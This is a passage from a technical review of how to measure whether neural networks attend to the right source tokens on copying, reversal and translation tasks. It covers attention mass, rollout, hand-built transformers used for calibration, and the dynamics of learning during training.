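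### The same networks on translation

Pruthi and colleagues also trained the three versions to translate image descriptions from English to German.

| Attention | BLEU | Attention mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Uniform | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| None | 14.9 | 0.0% |

Trained attention clearly helped here, and this time the ranking of all three versions held. Habacker and colleagues got BLEU scores of 24.9 with trained attention, 18.4 with uniform attention and 15.9 with no attention. But the attention mass is only about three and a half times the uniform level, compared with nineteen times in copying.

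This may be evidence that attention behaves differently on real language, but there are other possible causes. The word alignments are only estimates, and the score counts attention to useful context words as a mistake. Neighbouring hidden states may also contain the aligned word's information. The network was also far less accurate than on the artificial tasks. With trained attention, it got only 37% of the tokens right, according to figures that Habacker and colleagues obtained from the original study, so it may not have learned where to attend for many words.

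The synthetic tasks rule out wrong alignments and helpful context words by design, but we can't use them to determine which of the causes produced the 20.6%. That would require at least scoring the attention against human-made alignments.

### Comparison models for transformers

In a decoder-only transformer, attention is the only step that moves information between positions. A version with no attention would fail by construction, because it would have no access to the source token and could only guess. A useful comparison model must still move information between positions but restrict how the network controls that movement.

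Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, built two such models. In one, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values while the rest of the network learns. The attention weights still depend on the input, and the network can influence them by learning which vectors to feed into the frozen matrices. In the other, the attention weights are fixed random numbers, so the model mixes positions in the same way for every input.

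One of their tests was retrieval, in which the network reads up to 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one of those pairs, and has to write the second. This is close to copying by context matching. The standard transformer got 100% right, the one with frozen queries and keys 97.0%, and the one with fixed mixing 11.2%. So the attention weights had to depend on the input, but the network hardly needed to learn the query and key matrices themselves. On the addition of ten-digit numbers, both restricted models reached 100%, slightly more than the standard transformer's 98.6%, so a standard transformer's success at addition doesn't show that it needed learned attention weights.

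This distinction may also matter in translation. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) reports that a translation transformer lost only 1.1–2% BLEU when its attention parameters were frozen at random values. Replacing trained attention with uniform attention lowered the BLEU score of Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent network by 24%. The two systems differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that frozen random attention still responds to the input, while uniform attention doesn't.

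If all strings have the same length, a model can copy, reverse or flip them without its attention responding to the input. The gold alignment for these tasks depends only on the length, so one fixed table of weights, with a 1 at the source position for each output position, would be enough. To test whether attention responds to the input, the experimenter has to vary the lengths or choose a task in which the source positions depend on the tokens.

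### Copying across 24 network designs

Selective copying is such a task. Some input tokens are distractors, and the network has to copy only the others, in order, so the gold alignment depends on where the distractors fall. Zuhri and colleagues include it in Tasklets with ordinary copying and reversal, and compared 24 network designs on all three. In their selective copying task, each of the 128 input tokens is a distractor with a probability of 0.3.

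Standard transformers did better on these tasks than LSTMs, GRUs and state-space models. State-space models are recurrent networks that update their memory with simple scaling factors. But several delta-rule networks, another family of recurrent networks, did well. They store associations between keys and values in a matrix, and when a key comes up again, they correct its stored value instead of adding another. These networks compute no softmax weights over the input positions, so there is no attention map to inspect. Their success is further evidence that copying doesn't require attention, even at a length where ordinary recurrent networks struggle.

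Memory is one reason GRUs did badly here, even though the GRUs of Pruthi and colleagues got 84% or more without attention. Zuhri and colleagues deliberately kept the networks' states small. Their GRU has four layers of 64 numbers, or 256 in total, in which to store 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 292. Those tokens can hold up to 1,050 bits, or about 4 bits per number, compared with 0.6 for Pruthi and colleagues' longest strings.

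The other reason is that the two studies measure accuracy differently. In the Tasklets copying tasks, an output is correct only if every token is right. If mistakes were independent, a network with 96.4% token accuracy would get about 1% of 128-token strings right (0.964¹²⁸). It would need 99.92% token accuracy to reach 90%, the level at which Zuhri and colleagues call a task solved. A network that looks almost as good as one with attention in the first study could therefore look useless in the second.

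Tasklets is better suited to comparing whole designs than to isolating the effect of attention, because the designs also differ in how they represent positions and in other components. Zuhri and colleagues trained each design with three learning rates but only one random seed, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

### A minimum set of conditions and seeds

For a recurrent encoder-decoder, an experimenter needs at least three versions, with trained, uniform and no attention. For a transformer, the equivalents are trained attention, frozen queries and keys, and fixed weights. All versions should use the same data and be about the same size, and the experimenter should tune the learning rate separately for each. Pruthi and colleagues told Habacker and colleagues that they did no such tuning.

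Each version also needs enough training time. Wang's networks with attention learned copying in 60 to 103 passes through the data on average, while those without it ran to Wang's limit of 500. If training had stopped after 100 passes, the gap between the two would probably have looked larger than it is.

The tasks must be hard enough for the versions to score differently. In *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026), a standard transformer and a universal transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, both copied and reversed strings perfectly. They differed only on addition, where the standard transformer got 80% of characters right and the universal transformer got 66%. When all of Wang's networks with attention came close to 100%, Wang shrank their hidden states from 512 numbers to between 16 and 64 to bring out differences between the tasks. Longer strings would serve the same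 purpose.

Five seeds per version are enough for trained attention, where accuracy hardly varied between runs, but not always for the others. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 3 points, and only gaps of 7 points or more stand out clearly. With ten runs per version, gaps of about 5 points do. The experimenter should report the average and spread of all runs, because the best run can be misleading. Wang's simple recurrent network without attention got 43% of the strings right in its best copying run, but the average of the three runs was 15%, so the other two averaged about 1%.

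The results should include token and sequence accuracy, broken down by string length, along with the attention mass of the trained and uniform versions. One run took Habacker and colleagues about 20 to 25 minutes on a single graphics processor, so ten runs of three versions on all three tasks would take only about 34 hours.

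## Measuring how much attention falls on the source token

After training, the experimenter can compare the attention map for each test string with a gold alignment. Attention mass summarizes this comparison as one number, the average weight on the source token. A transformer produces many maps for each string, so its attention mass depends heavily on how the experimenter selects or combines them.

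### Scoring a single map

Suppose a network reverses strings of four tokens and produces this map for one of them:

| Output | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Source position | Weight on source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 |

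The mass is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.60)/4 = 0.60. Equal weights would give 0.25.

A simpler measure is the share of outputs whose largest weight is on the source token. Here it is 3 out of 4, because the largest weight in the third row is on position 3 instead of position 2. This measure ignores how large the weights are, but it can distinguish weak attention from misplaced attention. For example, a map might have a weight of 0.30 on the source in every row. The largest weight is then always on the source if the network spreads the other 0.70 evenly over the three remaining positions, but never if it puts all of it on one of them. The mass on the source is 0.30 in both cases, so it makes sense to report both measures.

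We can also rescale the mass so that equal weights score 0 and perfect attention scores 1:

rescaled mass = (mass − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47

In a decoder-only transformer, the chance level is lower than 1/n. The query for output t can attend to n + t positions, which are the n input tokens, the separator and the earlier outputs, so equal weights put 1/(n + t) on the source. This averages 0.16 for four tokens and about 0.69/n for long strings. Some experimenters may prefer to count only the weight on input tokens. If the source gets 0.30, the other input tokens 0.10 and the separator 0.60, the mass on the source is 0.30 over all positions but 0.75 over the input tokens alone. Either number is defensible, but readers need to know which one is being reported.

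Gopalani and Hu needed another formula, because their main transformer uses linear attention. It takes the products of queries and keys as weights and skips the softmax, so weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. Their attention progress measure is

APM = Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over the gold pairs / Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that query i gives to position j. To see why they use absolute values, take the weights 3, −2, 0.5 and −0.5, with the source in the first position. They add up to 1, so the source's signed share would be 300%. With absolute values it is 3/6, or 0.5.

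For ordinary softmax weights with one source per output, the measure equals attention mass (2.40/4 = 0.60 in the example). For linear attention, rows with large weights count more. If two rows have the weights (8, 2) and (0.1, 0.9) and the source comes first in both, the average share is 0.45 but the measure is 8.1/11, or 0.74. The sum over all pairs should leave out the rows of the input tokens, because they have no source token. In a copying task with softmax weights, including them would limit a perfect network's score to about 0.5.

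### Why mass depends on length

Equal weights give each of 10 positions a mass of 0.10, but with 50 positions, 0.10 is five times the chance level. Rescaling removes this difference, but the weight on the source also shrinks as the string gets longer, even if the scores stay the same. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, describe this dilution as a known drawback of softmax when the weight matrices have a fixed size.

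Take a head that always gives the source token a score 3 higher than any other token:

| Positions | Mass | Chance | Rescaled mass | Mass divided by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 14.5 |

The head does the same thing in all three rows, and its largest weight is always on the source. Yet the mass and rescaled mass fall by about two thirds, while the ratio to chance quadruples. An experimenter could use this table to argue either that attention gets worse with length or that it gets better.

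For a single softmax head, we can recover the difference in scores from the weight w on the source:

score advantage = ln(w / (1 − w)) + ln(n − 1)

This gives 3 at every length in the table. When the other positions have unequal scores, the formula compares the source's score with a kind of average of theirs. It doesn't apply to averages over heads or to rollout scores, and for those it is safest to report each length separately.

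### Many heads and layers

The simplest way to handle many heads is to average their maps. But if one head in a layer of eight puts all its weight on the source and the other seven put none there, the average weight on the source is only 0.125. The network could still copy perfectly, because later layers can use that one head's output.

Reporting the best head avoids this problem, but that head may score well by luck. Suppose a transformer has 144 heads that have learned nothing. For each of 16 outputs, each head attends to one randomly chosen position, which is the same in every string. On average, a head is right for one output in 16, but there is an 89% chance that the best head is right for at least four. Testing more strings of the same length doesn't help, because each head attends to the same positions in all of them. A fairer chance level would be the scores of the best heads from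 several untrained copies of the network, selected in the same way. It also helps to select the head on some lengths and score it on others.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tracks attention through the layers. For each layer, we average the attention maps of all heads, then average the result with the identity matrix to account for the skip connection. Multiplying the resulting matrices from the last layer down to the first gives a single map from the final positions back to the input tokens.

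Suppose there are two input positions and a query Q. In layer 1, position 2 gives 0.8 of its weight to position 1 and 0.2 to itself, while position 1 and Q attend only to themselves. In layer 2, Q gives 0.9 to position 2 and 0.1 to itself. Including the skip connection changes Q's row in layer 2 to 0, 0.45 and 0.55, and position 2's row in layer 1 to 0.40, 0.60 and 0. Token 1 therefore gets 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, and token 2 gets 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27.

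| Map for Q | Token 1 | Token 2 | Q itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 2 alone | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Layers multiplied, without skip connections | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

If token 1 is the source, its score is 0, 0.72 or 0.18, depending on the method. Rollout correctly finds the two-step route that the layer 2 map misses, but it gives the skip connection a weight of one half only by convention. A real layer may add a long vector to the running sum or hardly change it.

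All these methods use only the weights, but a weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes multiplying each weight by the length of that vector. In a transformer, the vector is the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, which the head scales by the weight and adds to the sum.

Suppose the vector at position 2 in the four-token example is four times as long as the others. In the third row, the products of weight and length are 0.10, 1.20, 0.50 and 0.10, so the source's share rises from 0.30 to 0.63. In the fourth row, they are 0.60, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, so the source's share falls from 0.60 to 0.38. The average share over all four rows is 0.56, close to the original 0.60, and the top position is again right in three rows. But the wrong row is now the fourth instead of the third, so two measures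 can give similar totals and still differ on individual outputs.

### AttentionSpan: low scores in models that reverse strings correctly

Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used rollout on pretrained language models in *Attend or Perish*. Their test collection, AttentionSpan, has five tasks: string reversal, long addition, long multiplication, value assignment (translating a string with a table given in the input) and a memory task called flip-flop. Each example comes with a gold alignment, a mask that marks the earlier tokens needed for each output token and can mark several per output.

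Three small models were fine-tuned (trained further) on the tasks. The reversal strings had 1 to 10 characters in training and 11 to 50 in the harder test, and each character was a separate token. The score is the share of rollout weight on the source tokens.

| Model | Short strings right | Long strings right | Characters right, long strings | Score, correct characters | Score, wrong characters |
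| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95.8% | 53.8% | 96.2% | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.0% | 21.8% | 76.3% | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 96.9% | 6.0% | 37.6% | 0.040 | 0.023 |

The scores are for the long strings. For short strings, the paper's first version reported a score of 0.084 for Llama, even though the model reversed 95.8% of them without a mistake. Attention spread equally over the string, the separator and the output so far would put about 0.17 on the source token, twice as much. The models also received an instruction with worked examples, which adds positions and lowers the chance level, so we can't tell whether 0.084 is above chance.

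Rollout can give almost any score to a model that finds the source perfectly. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 32 heads each. If a single head puts all its weight on the source and every other head attends to its own position, the rollout score is 1/64, or 0.016. If every other head attends to the first token of the prompt instead, the score is less than one in two million. If all 32 heads in one layer attend to the source and the heads in the other layers attend to their own positions, the score is 0.5. The model could write the correct character in all three cases.

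Spiegel and colleagues also looked at a single Llama head that followed the gold alignment on short strings. On longer strings, its attention stayed concentrated but moved to a distant, wrong token. A low rollout score alone could not have distinguished this from dilution.

They acknowledge two limitations. A model may spread its attention over irrelevant tokens and still work reliably, as long as those tokens hardly change the result. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each position separately and could cancel what attention brought in. They still maintain that a model that doesn't attend to the relevant tokens at all cannot be running the correct algorithm. This is reasonable, but softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero, so an experimenter would still have to decide how low a weight counts as no attention.

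### Whether errors go with low scores

In all three models, wrong characters had lower scores than correct ones, and Spiegel and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. Wrong characters also scored lower on value assignment, but the gap was large only for Llama (0.033 for correct characters and 0.013 for wrong ones). The corresponding scores were 0.013 and 0.012 for Qwen, and 0.050 and 0.049 for Gemma.

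On the flip-flop task, the first version of the paper reported the opposite, with 0.38 for wrong outputs and 0.19 for correct ones. Spiegel and colleagues published that version in February 2025 and dropped the comparison from their revision in July.

Liu and colleagues designed the task to test memory for a single bit. Each instruction is followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" marks it as a distraction, and after "read" the network has to reproduce the last bit stored. In "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", the final 0 comes from the first pair. Their transformers made occasional mistakes on unusual sequences, while a one-layer LSTM made none in 100 runs.

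Spiegel and colleagues added several memory cells and a "flip" instruction that reverses a stored bit, so the answer can depend on the last write and every flip since. If three flips follow a write, there are four source instructions, and equal attention would give them four times the total weight of one. Reads that follow many flips are probably also harder, so errors could have higher source-attention scores simply because they have more source tokens. The model could also start from the answer to an earlier read and apply only the flips after it, without using the original write.

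For reversal, length is another possible explanation. Longer strings probably contain more errors, and scores tend to be lower on them anyway. We can estimate how large a gap this would produce if attention had nothing to do with the errors. We assume that all lengths n from 11 to 50 are equally common and that the score is proportional to 1/n. We also assume that each model makes no mistakes up to a certain length, after which its share of wrong characters rises linearly with length, up to 100%. The reported accuracies determine where the rise starts and how steep it is.

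| Model | Score for correct characters divided by score for wrong ones | Same ratio from length alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.4 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7 | 1.8–1.9 |

The lower figures count every character equally, and the higher ones count every string equally. Under these assumptions, length alone would produce the whole gap for Qwen and Gemma and most of it for Llama. The real effect may be smaller, because the prompt also receives attention at every length, so scores may fall less steeply than 1/n. But the published averages don't rule out length as an explanation. A better comparison would match correct and wrong characters at the same output position in strings of the same length, since later outputs in reversal have more distant sources.

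Spiegel and colleagues have stronger evidence that attention matters here. When they raised the attention weights on the source tokens in selected heads, accuracy on long inputs rose by up to 90 percentage points, which an association between attention and length alone would not explain.

### Calibrating a measure on a transformer with known routing

A score of 0.05 is easier to interpret if we know what a perfect model would score. Experimenters can measure this on a transformer whose weights were written by hand or by a compiler, because they know from the weights where each output comes from. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) is a compiler that translates programs into transformer weights.

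A program that reverses a string can first use an attention step to find the string's length. If this step gives equal weight to a start marker and the n tokens, the marker receives 1/(n + 1), from which the program can calculate n. A later attention step then fetches the token from the mirrored position. For 16 tokens, the counting step puts 0.06 of its attention on the source token and the fetching step puts 1 on it. The average is 0.53, although the program works perfectly and needs both steps. A trained network might count in the same way, so its average could be low even if it reverses strings correctly.

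Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write code that set the weights of small transformers without training. It did this twice for each of 13 algorithmic tasks, and every resulting model got all 2,000 new test examples right.

One of the tasks is to reverse the order of three words, so that "cat_dog_pig=" becomes "pig_dog_cat". The model has one layer and one head, which puts all its weight on a single position:

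| Output | p | i | g | _ | d | o | g | _ | c | a | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position read | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The model represents the equals sign at position 12 the same way as an underscore, so it can write the first underscore from there. The effect on the attention mass depends on the gold alignment. If each underscore's source is the one in the same place in the input, the sources are positions 4 and 8, and the model attends correctly for 10 of 11 outputs, scoring 0.91. If the underscores swap places along with the words, the sources are 8 and 4, and the score is 9/11, or 0.82. Rollout would halve these scores to 0.45 and 0.41, because it assigns half the weight to the skip connection. Since this model makes no errors, a rollout score of 0.45 on this task would not show that a trained model had failed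 to find the source tokens.

The multiplication model is a harder test for attention mass as a measure. In its first layer, nearly all the attention goes to the multiplication sign, whose value vector is zero. The digits that the head needs together get at most about a trillionth of the weight, and the model scales up the tiny result. Attention mass on those digits would be practically zero even though the model multiplies five-digit numbers correctly. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector fixes this, because the multiplication sign then contributes nothing and the digits account for the whole total.

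Rollout does worse on a model that evaluates expressions of five bits joined by four operators. The model applies the same layer ten times, and each time every position takes in the result so far from the position before it. At the equals sign, rollout gives 0.25 to the middle bit but only about 0.01 each to the first and last bits, even though the last bit goes directly into the final operation. The method causes this pattern because it treats every layer as an equal chance of staying in place or moving back one position, so after ten layers the most likely distance is five. Without the skip connections, all the weight would end up on the first bit.

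To calibrate a measure for a trained model, an experimenter can start with a known model for the same task and change it one step at a time, for example by adding idle heads and layers, spreading the weights a little, or letting the source token travel through a neighbouring position. The versions that still produce the correct output give a range of scores that a working model can have. A trained model that scores within this range may be finding the source token, but the score doesn't prove it, because a model that fails to find the token may score the same.

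Mehta and colleagues had Claude describe each model in at most 200 words and rebuild it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic models reached 100% accuracy, but so did models Claude wrote without a description, so accuracy doesn't confirm that the description was right. The experimenter should therefore check the known model's routing directly. For the word-reversal model, which has only one attention map, printing that map would be enough.

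## Following attention during training

A trained network's attention map depends partly on when training stopped and on how fast different parts of the network learned. Training lowers the loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct token. Once the loss is close to zero, better attention barely lowers it further, so the map can stop improving well before it matches the gold alignment.

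A network can copy almost perfectly with very different attention weights on the source token, the one it should copy. Suppose the input has ten different tokens from a vocabulary of 50, and the output layer multiplies the attention weight on each token by a constant to get that token's score. If all the weight is on the source and the constant is 10, the right token scores 10 and the other 49 score 0, so softmax gives the right token a probability of 99.8%. If the weight on the source is 0.40, the other 0.60 is spread evenly over the rest of the input, and the constant is 30, then the right token scores 12, the other nine input tokens score 2 each, and the 40 tokens outside the input score 0. The right token's probability is then 99.9%.

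Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, found such differences in trained networks. Their one-layer transformers read strings from four classes, in which some tokens (the informative ones) occur in only one class and others occur in all of them. They trained every network until its loss was at most 0.001. The usual kind of transformer, with separate query, key, value and output matrices, made many correct predictions with little attention on the informative tokens. When the query and key matrices learned faster than the others, attention moved to the informative tokens and accuracy stayed the same.

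One experiment tested why attention stopped improving by holding its share on the informative tokens constant and training only the value and output matrices. A share of 0.2 was enough to bring the loss close to zero, and raising it beyond about 0.4 brought hardly any benefit. Several tokens identify the class in this task, so a network can miss some of them and still classify correctly. Copying lacks this redundancy because each output has only one source token, but the example with ten tokens still works.

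An experimenter can follow the process by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different points in training, running the same test strings through each, and recording the loss, the attention mass and the accuracy at each output position. The loss should cover only the output tokens. Random input tokens are unpredictable, so with 16 equally likely symbols, each input token would add at least ln 16, or 2.77, to the total loss on average, however well the network copies.

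The first checkpoints need to be close together. In Gopalani and Hu's main experiment, the loss was nearly flat between steps 50 and 150, so a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have missed this stage.

### Attention improves before the loss falls

Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer with one layer and one head on moving-window sums, in which every output after the first is the sum of two neighbouring inputs. They chose linear attention because softmax can produce very small gradients, which might cause a plateau on their own. The loss stayed almost flat for about 100 steps and then dropped suddenly. Their attention progress measure, the share of absolute weight on the gold positions, rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and the rise was already noticeable while the loss was still flat.

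During the plateau, the network got the first output right, which only requires copying the first input, but at later positions it tended to repeat the same token. The share of neighbouring outputs that were identical reached about 0.8 within 50 steps, compared with about 0.06 in correct outputs. The hidden states at all output positions except the first also came to point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. They were less similar before the attention step. One would expect this if attention hardly distinguished between input positions, because every output would then receive nearly the same mixture of inputs.

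These curves alone don't show that attention was limiting the network's progress, so Gopalani and Hu changed the attention during training. From a chosen step onwards, they multiplied the weights on the gold positions by a constant, for every output except the first. If a query gives equal weights to 24 positions, a factor of 10 raises the share of its two gold positions from 8% to 48%, and a factor of 0.2 lowers it to 2%.

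With a factor of 10 from the start, the network learned faster and the similarity between hidden states peaked at only about 0.6. Introducing the factor at step 25, 50 or 75 lowered the similarity immediately. Factors of 0.2 and 0.5 made the plateau much longer. But the factor stayed in place for the rest of training, so a network with a factor of 10 had an easier problem to solve. In linear attention, increasing the weights on some positions doesn't reduce the weights on others, so the factor also increases the total amount that attention adds to the hidden state.

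A second experiment avoids both problems. Gopalani and Hu took the token and position vectors and the query and key matrices from a finished network, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from random starting values. The new network had the right attention map from the beginning and learned much faster, without a significant plateau. The plateau remained when they instead froze the learned feed-forward layer, or the learned token and position vectors together with the output layer. Learning where to attend therefore seems to account for most of the delay.

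The plateau was very short on reversal and even shorter on copying, which Gopalani and Hu suggest is because these tasks are easier. On moving-window sums, softmax attention had a longer plateau than linear attention, and sudden learning also occurred with more layers, more heads and a different training algorithm.

In another task, the input includes a list specifying the order in which the network must write the tokens. During the plateau, the network wrote the right tokens in the wrong order. Token accuracy would show little of this progress, but a count of the input tokens that appear anywhere in the output would show it.

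Gopalani and Hu also examined early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of openly available language models. The Pythia models often repeated a single token, and in both families the hidden states were very similar to one another early in training. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, the average similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These checks did not measure attention progress, and the test questions had no gold alignment to compare attention with, so we can't tell from them whether slow attention learning also delays large language models.

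### Matching words before finding them

Attending to the source token is useful only if the network can turn that token into the right output. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, therefore propose that training has two stages. In the first, attention is still nearly uniform, and the network learns which input and output words go together from how often they co-occur. In the second, attention shifts to the input words that the network has already learned to translate.

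They tested this on LSTM encoder-decoders for translation. They froze one network's attention at uniform weights, trained the rest of it, and calculated, for each input position, the probability of the correct output word if the network attended only to that position. They then compared these probabilities with the attention of a normally trained network. On five datasets, the position with the largest attention weight was among the top 5% of positions by probability for 29% to 36% of output words, compared with 6% to 7% by chance.

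So the network with uniform attention had learned something about where attention would later go. But the agreement is far from complete, and the percentages come from the most favourable point in training. After long training with uniform attention, information about a word can spread to other hidden states, and the probabilities then no longer identify the word's position.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derive the same order mathematically for a simple attention layer. The layer receives T random vectors of d numbers each, and the right output depends on only one of them. Let w measure how far the output weights have learned the right transformation, and let a be the score advantage of the relevant position. Both start at 0, and early in training

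rate of change of w ≈ (1 + a) / (T√d)

rate of change of a ≈ w / (T√d)

At the start, w grows slowly and a doesn't grow at all. At one tenth of the time T√d, w is about 0.1 and a is only about 0.005. From then on each speeds up the other, and the loss eventually drops sharply. The time is proportional to T because uniform attention gives the relevant vector a weight of only 1/T, so longer inputs have a longer plateau.

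### Training strings that make copying hard to learn

If attention depends on matching words first, making the matches hard to learn should block it. Snell and colleagues did this by training a network to copy strings that all contained the same 40 words and differed only in their order.

A vocabulary of three words, A, B and C, is enough to show the problem. One training set contains all six orders of the three words, and another contains all six ordered pairs (AB, BA, AC, CA, BC and CB). The table lists the output words for the input strings that contain A.

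| Training set | Output contains A | Output contains B | Output contains C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All orders of A, B and C | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All ordered pairs | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

In the first set, A occurs with B and with C as often as with itself, so the counts don't show that an A in the input should become an A in the output. If the network averages plain word vectors with equal weights, it gets the same average for all six strings. In the second set, A occurs with itself twice as often as with B or with C.

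Snell and colleagues' control experiment resembles the second set. They drew 40 of 60 words for each string, so a word in the input always appeared in the output, while any other word appeared 66% of the time. All 20 networks learned to copy. When every string used the same 40 words, some of the 20 networks failed and learning was slower. The experiment supports only the claim that training sometimes fails, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that the model cannot learn the task.

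The networks that failed were still capable of copying these strings, because a network that can copy any 40 of 60 words can also copy every order of one particular set of 40. Whether training succeeded depended partly on the random starting values of the attention matrix. Snell and colleagues collected starting values that had led to success or failure with one head and combined them in networks with eight heads. These networks usually failed if all eight heads had bad starting values, but usually succeeded if even one had good ones. If half of all starting values were bad, eight heads with independently drawn values would all have bad ones only 0.4% of the time.

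The problem also affects experiments with unique tokens. When a string uses nearly the whole vocabulary, the network can learn little about the matches from co-occurrence. When a string has 16 tokens from a pool of 703, a given token appears with any particular other token only about 2% of the time, so the matches are easy to learn.

Co-occurrence may also help explain why moving-window sums had a longer plateau than copying. In copying, a 7 in the input guarantees a 7 in the output, but in the moving-window task it barely helps predict which sums will appear.

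Networks may fail to learn the right attention even when the matches are easy to learn. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues trained networks to apply the same arbitrary reordering to every string of 40 words. They again drew the words from a vocabulary of 60, so the counts were as informative as in copying. The networks always failed, although they learned copying perfectly within 300 steps. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to the LSTM's tendency to learn attention that moves through the input in order.

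### How much data a copy head needs

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study how the number of training strings affects the final attention map. Their theory concerns copy heads, which attend to the previous position and form the first part of the induction heads that do context matching. The model must output the previous token at every position except the first, where it must output the last token of the string. It has one layer, one head and no mask.

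The theory assigns a cost to every possible attention map. One part of the cost is higher for maps that require large network weights, and the other is higher for maps that predict the training strings badly. With more strings, prediction errors count for more, so a map that was too expensive can become the best choice. Lavie and colleagues use the symmetry of the task to reduce all maps to mixtures of two patterns, equal attention everywhere and perfect copying. For softmax attention and strings of n tokens, if the copying pattern has the share s,

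weight on the source token = s + (1 − s)/n

weight on every other position = (1 − s)/n

This s is the rescaled attention mass. With 25 tokens and s = 0.5, the source gets 0.52 and every other position gets 0.02.

Lavie and colleagues compared their calculations with trained networks, using strings of 25 tokens from five symbols.

| Training strings | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
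| 20 | Equal weights | No contribution to the output |
| 100 | Equal weights | Equal weights |
| 300 | Sudden change to copying | First signs of copying |
| 800 | Copying | Clear copying |

For softmax attention, the objective has two minima, one at or near equal weights and one near copying. At about 300 strings the copying minimum becomes the lower one, so the best attention map changes abruptly and the loss drops. Linear attention can also have weights near zero everywhere, because its weights don't have to sum to 1. As the number of strings grows, it first gives all positions the same weight, which lets the network detect which tokens are common in the string. It then shifts gradually towards copying. The first change comes at about 23 strings in the calculation, while the paper places it at about 100 in the experiments.

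The theory also predicts that, for long strings, the amount of data required grows roughly in proportion to n(ln n)² with softmax attention and n^1.5 with linear attention, where n is the string length. Going from 25 to 50 tokens nearly triples the amount in both cases. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies it by about 2.4 with softmax attention and 2.8 with linear attention.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in softmax networks appears without warning, while Gopalani and Hu measured gradual progress, mainly with linear attention. These findings may be compatible because the studies vary different things. Lavie and colleagues compare networks after training them on different amounts of data, while Gopalani and Hu follow one network that gets new data at every step. Attention could improve gradually in a network with 400 training strings and never improve in one with 200, however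 long it trains.

The theory identifies the best map, but training doesn't always find it. Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks for each amount of data. All the softmax networks reached the best solution, but some linear ones got stuck at a higher loss. The comparison for ordinary training leaves these out, so the close match between theory and experiment for linear attention applies only to successful runs. The theory also assumes very long hidden vectors and a strong penalty on large weights, so the figure of 300 strings doesn't carry over to other networks.

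### How many runs, and how long

When some runs learn a task and others fail, their average accuracy may not match that of any single run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports this for addition, where networks that differed only in their random seed split into two groups, one good and one poor at adding longer numbers. If a share f of runs fails, the probability that k runs include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

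| Share of runs that fail | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

Five runs are therefore too few to rule out occasional failures. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of training AI agents, a second group of runs became visible only with the tenth seed, and even then the statistical evidence was weak. Twenty runs are a reasonable minimum for small networks on copying tasks. If all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

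The experimenter should plot every run separately. If 20 networks each learn suddenly but at different steps, their average accuracy rises smoothly and makes the learning look gradual.

A flat loss is a poor reason to stop training, because attention may still be improving. The time limit should also increase with string length. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with two-layer transformers, the plateau's duration grew as the length to the power of 0.8, so doubling the length made the plateau about 74% longer. For networks that learn the task, the experimenter should compare attention mass at equal loss, then keep training for a while to see whether it is still changing.

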